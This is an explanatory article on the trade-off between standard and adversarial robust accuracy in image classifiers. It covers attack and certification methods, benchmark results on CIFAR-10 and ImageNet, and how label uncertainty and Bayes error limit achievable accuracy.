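# Standard accuracy and adversarial robustness in classifiers: how they differ and what label uncertainty does to each

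## Standard accuracy and robust accuracy

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Its standard accuracy is the probability that it labels an unaltered input correctly. Its robust accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels both the original input and every altered version an adversary could make within a small, stated limit. Ordinary training usually produces image classifiers with high standard accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

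Training methods that raise robust accuracy have so far lowered standard accuracy. In *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of 186 robust image classifiers with ordinary ones, no robust classifier matched the best ordinary one on unaltered images. Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is label uncertainty, which means that a single input, such as a blurred photograph of an animal, can have more than one label with positive probability. Others involve conflicts between the features a classifier relies on, or the extra data, model size and computation that robustness seems to require. Comparing these explanations requires exact definitions of both kinds of accuracy.

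### Classifiers, losses and adversarial examples

A classifier f takes an image as a vector x of pixel values. In theory, researchers assume that each input x and its label y are drawn as a pair (x, y) from a fixed probability distribution, called the data distribution. Nobody fully knows this distribution for real photographs, so researchers estimate accuracy on a test set, a sample of labelled inputs not used in training.

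A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Neural networks learn by following gradients, but the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so training uses a smooth substitute. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the network assigns to the correct label.

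The modern study of robustness began when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took correctly classified images and searched for the smallest change, by Euclidean length, that would make a network give each one a chosen wrong label. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see but made the network misclassify the image. They called the changed images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) left the images barely readable, yet a network still labelled 51% of them correctly, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, also misclassified a sizeable share of the adversarial examples, which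 suggests that the weakness is not specific to one training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the cause is mostly addition. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an adversary moves each of n values by ε, always in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With an average weight of 0.1 and an ε of 0.03, the sum shifts by about 9, although no single value has moved by more than 3% of its range. Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient:

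x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here L is the training loss and θ denotes the network's parameters. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, this attack caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training on both altered and ordinary images reduced the error rate on altered images to 17.9%.

### The radius

The adversary can change an input by at most a radius ε, measured in some norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value. In the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

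Digital images usually store each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 therefore lets the adversary raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. For example, a value of 100 can end anywhere from 92 to 108. The adversary chooses the change to each value separately.

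An ℓ2 radius instead limits the combined size of the changes to all values. A common choice is 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. This lets the adversary move one value by half its range, or move all 3,072 values by a little more than 2 of their 255 steps each. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits each allow some changes that the other forbids, so a figure for robust accuracy means little without its norm and radius. Both norms are used to approximate whether two images look the same to a person. Whether a change within the radius can alter what a picture shows is a separate empirical question.

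### The two objectives

Write 1{…} for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E for the average over the data distribution. The two error rates are then

standard error = E [ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ]

robust error = E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

and each accuracy is 1 minus the corresponding error. The only difference is the maximum. Standard error depends on what the classifier does at x, and robust error on the worst it does anywhere in the ball of radius ε around x.

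The adversary can leave x unchanged, because x lies in its own ball. The maximum loss over the ball is therefore at least as large as the loss at x, and this remains true when both are averaged over inputs. It follows that a classifier's robust accuracy cannot exceed its standard accuracy. The two are equal at ε = 0, and increasing the radius can lower robust accuracy but cannot raise it, because the larger ball contains the smaller one.

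Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave the difference a name. Take any input that counts towards robust error. Either the classifier already mislabels x, in which case the adversary has nothing to do, or it labels x correctly and mislabels some other point within the radius. No input belongs to both groups, so their probabilities add up:

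robust error = standard error + boundary error

Boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels some point within the perturbation radius of x. Such inputs lie close to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on the split of robust error into standard error and boundary error. One term of its loss penalizes incorrect labels, another pushes the boundary away from the data, and a single parameter sets the balance between them.

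Suppose a classifier labels nine of ten test inputs correctly. An adversary then tries every change within the radius, and the classifier still labels six of the nine correctly under all of them. Standard accuracy is 90% and robust accuracy is 60%. Robust error is 40%, of which 10 points come from the input that was already misclassified and 30 points are boundary error, from the three inputs that the adversary could get misclassified.

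So far, we have compared the standard and robust accuracy of a single classifier. Another classifier might label eight of the ten inputs correctly and keep all eight correct under attack, which gives 80% on both measures and no boundary error. Choosing between these two classifiers means giving up some standard accuracy or some robust accuracy. A third classifier with 90% on both is algebraically possible, however. Whether one exists depends on the data, and training may not find it even if it does.

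### Adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the search for a robust classifier as one optimisation problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change δ that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the inputs the attack produces. The label y stays fixed when the attack changes the input. Goodfellow and colleagues had already compared the procedure to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points.

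Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. For an ℓ∞ radius, one step is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π ( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The attack computes the gradient, which is how the loss changes with each pixel value, and moves each value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted one. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the radius was 8 steps on the 0–255 scale and α was 2. A value that starts at 100 and keeps a positive gradient goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. In training, the attack started from a random point within the permitted range and took seven such steps. The network's parameters were then updated as if the altered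 image were the real one.

Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack reaches the true maximum. Neither condition holds for these networks, so the method is justified by its results in practice. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the one-step method at large radii, the networks resisted that attack but had no resistance to PGD. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. By the decomposition, its standard error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%, since the attack may have missed some adversarial examples.

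### Attacks overestimate, proofs underestimate

Robust accuracy depends on how the classifier labels every point in a ball around each input, and there are far too many points to check. An attack that finds a misclassified point shows that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed attack does not show that it is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. The accuracy measured under an attack, called attack accuracy, is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy.

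The overestimate can be large. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) re-tested 49 published classifiers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. A common cause is a vanishing gradient. If a network assigns its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, and PGD has no direction to follow. One network in the study kept 79.67% accuracy against a gradient attack on the cross-entropy loss, close to its standard accuracy of 81.30%, but other attacks reduced it to about 40%.

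Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, has become the standard test. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses, one that looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one that uses random search and needs no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

A proof works from the other side. For each wrong label, a verifier computes a lower bound on the margin, the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, that holds over the entire ball. If every bound is positive, no point in the ball can receive a wrong label. The cheapest technique, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value by the interval it may occupy and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer. The resulting intervals are valid but often much too wide, so many inputs that are in fact robust fail the test.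 Exact verification avoids this slack, but the problem is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a completed proof, can therefore only underestimate robust accuracy. On any given set of inputs,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy ≤ standard accuracy

The second quantity, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls "true robust accuracy", is usually unknown. The training method strongly affects how tightly the neighbouring figures bound it, as three networks illustrate. The MNIST figures come from Croce and Hein, and the CIFAR-10 figures from De Palma's *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

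| Network and ℓ∞ radius | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy (AutoAttack) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, certified training | 98.38% | 93.96% | 93.32% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, certified training | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, adversarial training | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |

For the MNIST network, attack and proof agree to within a percentage point. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network they leave almost everything open. The zero does not mean that the network is defenceless. It means that the verifier, with up to 600 seconds per image, completed no proof for any of the 500 images that De Palma submitted to it. (Both certified figures for CIFAR-10 rest on those 500 images, so the comparison with attack accuracy on the full test set is approximate.)

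The methods give different results because they minimise different losses. Adversarial training lowers the loss at a point found by an attack, and this loss is a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball. Certified training also uses an upper bound, computed from the intervals, which pushes the network towards functions that are easy to verify. In De Palma's comparison, certified training reduced standard accuracy by 23 points and also reduced accuracy under attack.

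### What counts as an error under attack

Every formula so far compares the answer at the altered input x′ with y, the label of the original input. The literature also uses other comparisons, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the options into three conventions. In the table, c is the true labelling, assumed for simplicity to give each input exactly one label.

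| Convention | x′ is an error when | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Original label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance, constant in the ball |
| True label | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | error region, exact in the ball |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | – |

The three conventions agree if the classifier is right at x and the true label stays the same throughout the ball. An imperceptible change to a photograph of a truck leaves it a photograph of a truck, so for small radii on clear images the choice of convention makes no difference. In other cases the choice can matter a great deal. A classifier that labels every input "truck" is perfectly robust under the prediction-change convention. A classifier that is right about every possible input can still do badly under the original-label convention, because the true label may change within the radius and the prediction correctly changes with it.

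Zhang and colleagues' toy example is an extreme case of this. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, in stripes of width ε that alternate between negative and positive labels. The classifier that follows the stripes has zero standard error, but its robust error under the original-label convention is 100%, because every input has an oppositely labelled neighbour within the radius. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% error on both measures, and no classifier has a lower robust error. This conflict between accuracy and robustness disappears under the true-label convention, where the classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that as the radius grows to cover the whole input space, the best classifier under the original-label convention becomes a constant, while under the true-label convention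 it is the true labelling.

For this reason, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) preferred the true-label convention for theoretical work in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*. This convention is not always more lenient. If the true label changes within the ball and the classifier's answer does not, only the true-label convention counts an error. But test sets have labels only for the original images, so, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, error under this convention usually can't be measured. Benchmarks such as AutoAttack's use the original label, as does robust accuracy as defined above.

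*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) shows that the supposed trade-off between standard and robust accuracy can disappear when adversarial changes are defined against a reference labelling g, such as human judgement. Changing an input x to x′ counts as adversarial only if g gives both the same label and the classifier agrees with g at x but not at x′. Suppose g is a Bayes classifier, meaning one with the lowest standard error that any classifier can reach. A classifier that copies g then has the lowest possible standard error, and it has no adversarial error because it never disagrees with g. It therefore minimises any weighted sum of the two errors.

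That result follows easily because the definition exempts exactly the points where the conflict would arise. It also requires the reference labelling to be optimal. If the people who supply the labels make systematic errors, weighting robustness heavily moves the classifier towards those errors and away from the best standard accuracy.

Suggala and colleagues proved that, under the original-label convention, whether robustness reduces accuracy depends on a margin condition. The condition requires that some Bayes classifier, with probability 1, predicts the same label throughout the ball around an input. If it holds, the classifiers that minimise the combined error are Bayes classifiers, and robustness does not reduce accuracy. If no Bayes classifier satisfies it, the minimisers are no longer Bayes classifiers once the weight on robustness is large enough.

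One test case uses two squares of side 2 in the plane, separated by a gap of width 2. In the right-hand square 70% of the labels are positive, and in the left-hand square 30% are, so no classifier can have a standard error below 30%. A vertical line through the middle of the gap achieves this error and is at least 1 away from every input. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 samples with the original-label objective kept a standard error of 30% for every ℓ∞ radius up to 1. Beyond 1 the error could rise, but only when robustness had enough weight in the objective. The conflict between standard and robust accuracy comes from a change in the more likely label within the radius, so there is no conflict below a radius of 1 even though the labels are highly uncertain.

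Even when standard and robust accuracy do not conflict, ordinary training is not necessarily enough to make a classifier robust. Suggala and colleagues also constructed linear classifiers whose standard error is within 2 percentage points of the optimum but whose adversarial error is at least 95%, even by their own more forgiving definition. These classifiers put tiny weights on many irrelevant features. The weights hardly affect performance on ordinary inputs, but an adversary can cause errors by changing many of those features slightly.

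Even where the margin condition fails, the most robust classifier may still be close to the Bayes classifier. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, studied two-class problems under the original-label convention, with no restriction on the shape of the classifier. They proved that the region the most robust classifier labels positive lies within a distance proportional to √ε of the Bayes classifier's positive region, or proportional to ε if the Bayes classifier's boundary is smooth. A small radius therefore moves the best boundary only slightly, provided that one label becomes clearly more likely than the other on either side of it. The guarantee is weaker for images because, in the smooth case, the constant of proportionality typically grows with the number of input values, and even a CIFAR-10 photograph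 has 3,072.

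## How much accuracy robust classifiers give up in practice

No one has yet proved how much standard accuracy a robust classifier of photographs must lose, so researchers measure the loss on benchmarks. They compare the robust classifier with an ordinary one, and the size of the loss depends heavily on which ordinary classifier they choose.

### The loss against an ordinary classifier

*VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel published in July 2026, takes its 186 robust models from *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain. The leaderboard tests every model with AutoAttack and excludes some kinds of defence, such as those that add randomness, because they often hinder gradient attacks without making the classifier more robust. The models fall into four tracks, of which two use CIFAR-10, one uses CIFAR-100 (photographs of the same size in 100 classes),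 and one uses ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

Bunzel subtracted the standard accuracy of an ordinary classifier from that of each robust model. The ordinary classifier was the best on the Papers with Code leaderboard for that dataset, the median on that leaderboard, or a network with the same architecture as the robust model. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

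| Track | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Against the best | Against the median | Against the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

On the first track, the best ordinary classifier scores 99.50%, while the average robust model scores about 87.5%. Many of the robust models are WideResNets, a family of convolutional networks whose ordinary versions score about 95% or 96%. About 4.4 points of the 12-point gap therefore come from comparing a WideResNet with a better ordinary classifier, and would remain without any robust training. The choice of ordinary classifier matters even more on ImageNet, where those on the leaderboard range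 from 38.1% to 91.0%.

An organisation deciding whether to deploy a robust classifier would otherwise deploy the best ordinary one it can run, so the larger figure is closer to the accuracy it would give up. The same-architecture figure is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost through adversarial training itself.

That estimate is still rough because nobody had published the ordinary accuracy of the exact architecture for 94 of the models, so *VanillaBench* uses the accuracy of a related one. For example, it assigns WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers, each 16 times the basic width) the 95.34% accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. For the 90 models with exact matches, the average loss is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks, 4.0 under ℓ2 attacks, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (based on only ten models) and 8.5 on ImageNet.

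Even models with the same architecture differ in training. *VanillaBench* uses 96.0% as the ordinary accuracy of a WideResNet-28-10, while Croce and colleagues list an ordinary network of that architecture at 94.78%. About a quarter of the robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track used extra training data, and their ordinary counterparts may not have. Bunzel also computed the baselines without ordinary models that used extra data, but the labels used to exclude them are not always right. On ImageNet, the best model "without extra data" has the same 91.0% accuracy as CoCa, which was pretrained on huge collections of images and text.

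A few robust models are more accurate than their matched baselines, but by 0.4 points at most. On the ℓ2 track, these include several WideResNet-70-16 networks whose baseline is the smaller WideResNet-40-8 substitute, so the comparison is weak evidence that a model can gain robustness without losing accuracy.

Robust classifiers give up less standard accuracy than they used to. On ImageNet, the average standard accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 77.35% in 2024, while the best standard accuracy of any model rose only from 87.54% to 91.00%. More robust models also tend to have higher standard accuracy. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track average 93.65% on unaltered images, about 6 percentage points more than the track as a whole. This is compatible with a trade-off within any one training set-up, because a better set-up can raise both standard and robust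 accuracy.

Test images are mostly clear photographs, so standard accuracy can miss losses on degraded images. Croce and colleagues ran four CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The ordinary network labelled 74.4% correctly, compared with between 22.0% and 38.8% for the three adversarially trained ones. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which improves accuracy on average across all the kinds of image corruption in their benchmark.

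### The drop under attack

The standard accuracy that a robust classifier loses relative to an ordinary one is easy to confuse with the gap between the robust classifier's own standard and robust accuracy. That gap is the boundary error defined earlier, and it can be large even when the loss relative to an ordinary classifier is small.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* is an adversarially trained WideResNet-94-16 whose internal features Amini and colleagues modified after training, using a method they call MeanSparse. Its standard accuracy is 93.60%, 5.9 points below the 99.5% of the best ordinary classifier. AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lowers its accuracy by another 18.3 points, to 75.28%. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has a slightly higher standard accuracy, 94.78%, but AutoAttack reduces it to 0%.

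The figure of 75.28% is probably too high. By May 2026, Croce and colleagues listed the same model at 73.10%, and their figures for MeanSparse on the other three tracks are also 2.5 to 3.2 points below those in *VanillaBench*. RobustBench accepts results from attacks designed for one particular defence, and a stronger attack of this kind would explain the lower figures. With these figures, MeanSparse no longer has an advantage, because on every track a network of the same architecture without the modification scores slightly higher on both standard and attack accuracy.

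The leader on the main CIFAR-10 track is such a network, a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained for a study of scaling laws. It has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% attack accuracy. It dates from 2024, and the leaderboard has no models from 2025 or 2026.

### Hybrid classifiers

On the three ℓ∞ tracks, the robust classifiers that lose the least standard accuracy are hybrids that combine an ordinary network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, by Bai and colleagues, mixes the outputs of two trained networks through a nonlinear function, without training either further. On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists it with 95.19% standard accuracy and 70.08% accuracy under AutoAttack, or 69.71% under an attack adapted to the hybrid. Its standard accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. *VanillaBench* reports a loss of 4.27 points for MixedNUTS, but bases this on a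 score of 95.23%, which belongs to an earlier hybrid by the same group.

A simpler, linear mixture shows why combining networks can help. Let p be the probabilities from the ordinary network and q those from the robust one, and give the robust network a weight w:

mixed probability = (1 − w) · p + w · q

Suppose w, the robust network's weight in the mixture, is 0.75, and the robust network gives "truck" 0.7 and "car" 0.2 even on the worst altered image. The adversary can easily fool the ordinary network into giving "car" a probability of 1. The mixture then gives "truck" 0.525 and "car" 0.40, so its answer is still right. In general, the ordinary network cannot change the answer if the robust network's top probability leads the next by more than (1 − w)/w, which is one third here.

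Now suppose the robust network narrowly mislabels an unaltered truck, with 0.45 for "car" and 0.40 for "truck", while the ordinary network gives "truck" a probability close to 1. The mixture then gives the right answer. The method therefore works well if the robust network is confident when it is right and less confident when it is wrong.

Correcting such an image need not lower robust accuracy. The robust network mislabelled it without an attack, so it already counted towards robust error. When the hybrid labels the unaltered image correctly, the image moves from standard error to boundary error, and robust error, the sum of the two, stays the same.

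The leaderboard figures come close to this ideal. The table compares MixedNUTS with a single robust network of the same architecture as its robust component, using figures from Croce and colleagues.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Single network, standard | Single network, under attack | MixedNUTS, standard | MixedNUTS, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 95.19% | 69.71% |
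| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.92% | 59.56% | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, the hybrid gains almost 8 points of standard accuracy and loses less than 1 point of accuracy under attack. The gap between the two grows from 32.6 to 41.3 points, even though the hybrid is the better classifier for most purposes. A large drop under attack therefore does not by itself show that a robust classifier is poor.

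A hybrid is still one function from images to labels, so its results show that a classifier can avoid much of the standard accuracy loss of a single adversarially trained network and stay nearly as robust. They do not show that the trade-off is gone, because accuracy under attack falls by about one percentage point on each dataset and the hybrid's standard accuracy is still below that of the best ordinary classifiers. The hybrid also needs two large networks to label each image.

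### The further cost of a proof

Certified training, which aims for robustness that a verifier can prove, costs considerably more standard accuracy than adversarial training.

The earliest methods trained only on a verifier's lower bounds for the margin between the correct label and each wrong one. Interval bound propagation gives bounds so loose that a network must become very simple to satisfy them. De Palma cites 68.06% standard and 56.18% certified accuracy for this approach on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255.

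Current methods also use an attack. One of them, CC-IBP, computes a mixed margin for each wrong label,

mixed margin = (1 − α) · margin on the attacked image + α · lower bound on the margin

and applies the cross-entropy loss to the result. With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is training on the bounds alone. Suppose the attack leaves a comfortable margin of 4, but the lower bound is −20. With α = 0.01 the mixed margin is 3.76, and the network has little reason to change. With α = 0.5 it is −8, and training pushes hard to tighten the bound. De Palma used 0.01 at a radius of 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255, where the starting intervals are four times as wide.

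De Palma's own contribution is training the certified network to reproduce the internal features of a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, while also minimizing the mixed loss. At 2/255, this raised average standard accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by a point to 55.18%, while certified accuracy stayed at about 35%.

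Comparing one student with its teacher at 2/255 separates being robust from being provably robust:

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (adversarial training) | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student (certified training) | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |

The certified figures cover the first 500 test images, so the verifier completed a proof for only six of them on the teacher. The teacher still withstands AutoAttack slightly better than the student. Adversarial training makes a network robust but does not tighten the bounds that a proof needs. The teacher's robust accuracy could be anywhere from about 1% to 73%, whereas the student's is between about 64% and 71%. The teacher may well be more robust, but a user who needs a guarantee has to choose the student and give up 6.7 points of standard accuracy.

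*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) raised certified accuracy slightly further, to 65.08% at 2/255 and 35.84% at 8/255, by training the student to match the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal features. Standard accuracy again fell, to 79.21% and 53.69%, so the new method partly trades standard accuracy for certified accuracy. When Melis and colleagues retrained De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, it certified only 59.80% at 2/255, almost 5 points less than De Palma had reported, so one-point differences between published methods mean little.

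Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, object to comparing methods by single results, since most have settings, such as α, that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy. They automatically tuned four methods and compared the full range of trade-offs each could reach. At a radius of 2/255, the newer methods were clearly better. At 8/255, all four methods, including plain interval bound propagation, achieved some of the best combinations of standard and certified accuracy, and the differences were small. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

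Researchers often choose settings by their performance on the test images, as De Palma did, so published results are likely to be somewhat optimistic. When Kaulen and colleagues instead chose settings using images held out from the training set, every method gave worse combinations of standard and certified accuracy.

SortNet, a different kind of network, does better at 8/255. Its architecture prevents its outputs from changing by more than its input does, which makes a guarantee easy to compute. De Palma lists it with 54.84% standard and 40.39% certified accuracy. The certified figure is still 33 points below the leaderboard's best accuracy under attack at the same radius, and nobody knows how much of the gap comes from weaker networks and how much from the difficulty of proving robustness. At 2/255, Melis and colleagues reach 65.08%, which is much closer to the 67.49% that one analysis,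 based on label uncertainty, gives as the highest possible certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

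## Label uncertainty and the error no classifier can avoid

The 67.49% figure comes from *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024). Zhang and Sun derived it from the Bayes error, the lowest standard error any classifier can reach on a given distribution. They report Bayes errors of 3.1% to 5.2% for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Yet the best CIFAR-10 classifiers mislabel only about 0.5% of the test images, which should be impossible if the Bayes error is that high.

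### Why no classifier can do better

The posterior probability p(k|x) is the probability that the label is k, given the input x. Bayes' theorem gives it in terms of how common each class is and how often that class produces x:

p(k|x) = p(x|k) · P(k) / p(x)

Here P(k) is the share of inputs in class k, p(x|k) is the density of x within that class, and p(x) is its density over all classes.

Suppose a blurred image has a posterior probability of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer". A classifier that answers "cat" is wrong with probability 0.3. The probability of error is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.9 for "deer". Choosing at random among the three cannot bring the error below 0.3, because the error is then a weighted average of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9.

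In general, the answer f(x) is wrong with probability 1 − p(f(x)|x), and this is smallest for the label with the highest posterior probability. A Bayes classifier gives that label at every input. Since no classifier does better at any single input, none does better on average:

standard error of f = E [ 1 − p(f(x)|x) ] ≥ E [ 1 − maxₖ p(k|x) ] = Bayes error

The Bayes error is a lower limit for any classifier, whatever its architecture or training, so a larger network or more data can bring the error closer to this limit but not below it. The Bayes error is zero if every input has one certain label. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum of 90% when all ten labels are equally likely for every input.

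### An example with two overlapping classes

Take two equally common classes whose inputs are single numbers. Inputs in the negative class follow a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and inputs in the positive class follow one with mean +1 and the same standard deviation. The ratio of the positive density to the negative density at x simplifies to e²ˣ, so

p(positive|x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ)

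This exceeds one half exactly when x is above 0. The best classifier therefore answers "positive" above 0 and "negative" below it. It is wrong about a positive input when that input falls more than one standard deviation below its mean. The probability of this is Φ(−1), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Negative inputs give the same probability by symmetry, so

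Bayes error = Φ(−1) = 15.87%

Most of the error comes from inputs near the threshold. The best answer is wrong 27% of the time at x = 0.5, but less than 2% of the time at x = 2. In this example, both posterior probabilities are positive everywhere, so 100% of inputs have uncertain labels, although the Bayes error is only 15.87%.

### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Someone who did not know the two means would have to estimate the threshold from labelled examples. If a small sample led them to put it at 0.5 instead of 0, they would mislabel 30.9% of positive inputs and 6.7% of negative ones, an average of 18.8%.

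The extra 2.9 points come from epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty due to limited data. More examples would move the estimated threshold towards 0 and remove this extra error. The remaining 15.87% comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which persists even with unlimited data. Only aleatoric uncertainty contributes to the Bayes error, because the formula uses the true posterior probabilities, not estimates of them.

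Aleatoric uncertainty still depends on what the classifier can observe. If the classifier received a second, independent measurement of each object with the same spread, it could average the two, and the Bayes error would fall to Φ(−√2), or 7.9%. Discarding part of an input cannot lower the Bayes error, since a classifier with the full input could ignore that part.

### Where label uncertainty in images comes from

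A photograph usually shows one definite object, but its label can still be uncertain because different scenes could have produced the same pixels. The label's probability refers to all of those scenes. Zhang and Sun illustrate this with a picture that looks like a cat but could show the back of a dog. Blurring, compressing or shrinking an image discards information that might have identified the object, and CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

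Some pictures are ambiguous because the boundaries between categories are unclear. A sharper photograph of a vehicle halfway between a car and a truck would not settle its label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) note in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* that CIFAR-10 contains a number of images close to category boundaries, while the makers of some other datasets selected good examples of each class.

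Annotators also disagree because of limited skill or attention. One may click the wrong button, and another may be bad at telling deer from horses in tiny pictures. In a table of votes, these errors look the same as aleatoric uncertainty, even though the image might contain enough information to determine the label.

### Estimating Bayes error from human labels

Computing the Bayes error of a real dataset requires the posterior probabilities, but a benchmark normally has only one label per image. If that label is treated as certain, the estimated Bayes error is zero. Researchers therefore ask many people to label the same image and use each label's share of the votes as an estimate of its probability. These shares are called soft labels.

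Peterson and colleagues collected soft labels for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, creating a dataset called CIFAR-10H. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 2,571 people each sorted 200 images into the ten classes. They saw the 32-by-32 versions and were told to answer as quickly and accurately as possible, with no time limit. Every 20 trials included an obvious image as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 participants who scored below 75% on these. The final dataset has 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image.

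For most images, the annotators largely agreed. More than a third of the images received more than one label, according to Zhang and Sun, but one dissenting vote out of 51 is enough to put an image in that group. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) gives more than 80% of the images an uncertainty score below 0.1. It also finds that the images classifiers get wrong tend to have greater label uncertainty.

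The votes contain some information about the images that the fixed labels lack, so the disagreement is not just careless clicking. Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the soft labels and compared them with networks trained on one fixed label per image. The soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a set of less typical pictures, such as zebras under "horse".

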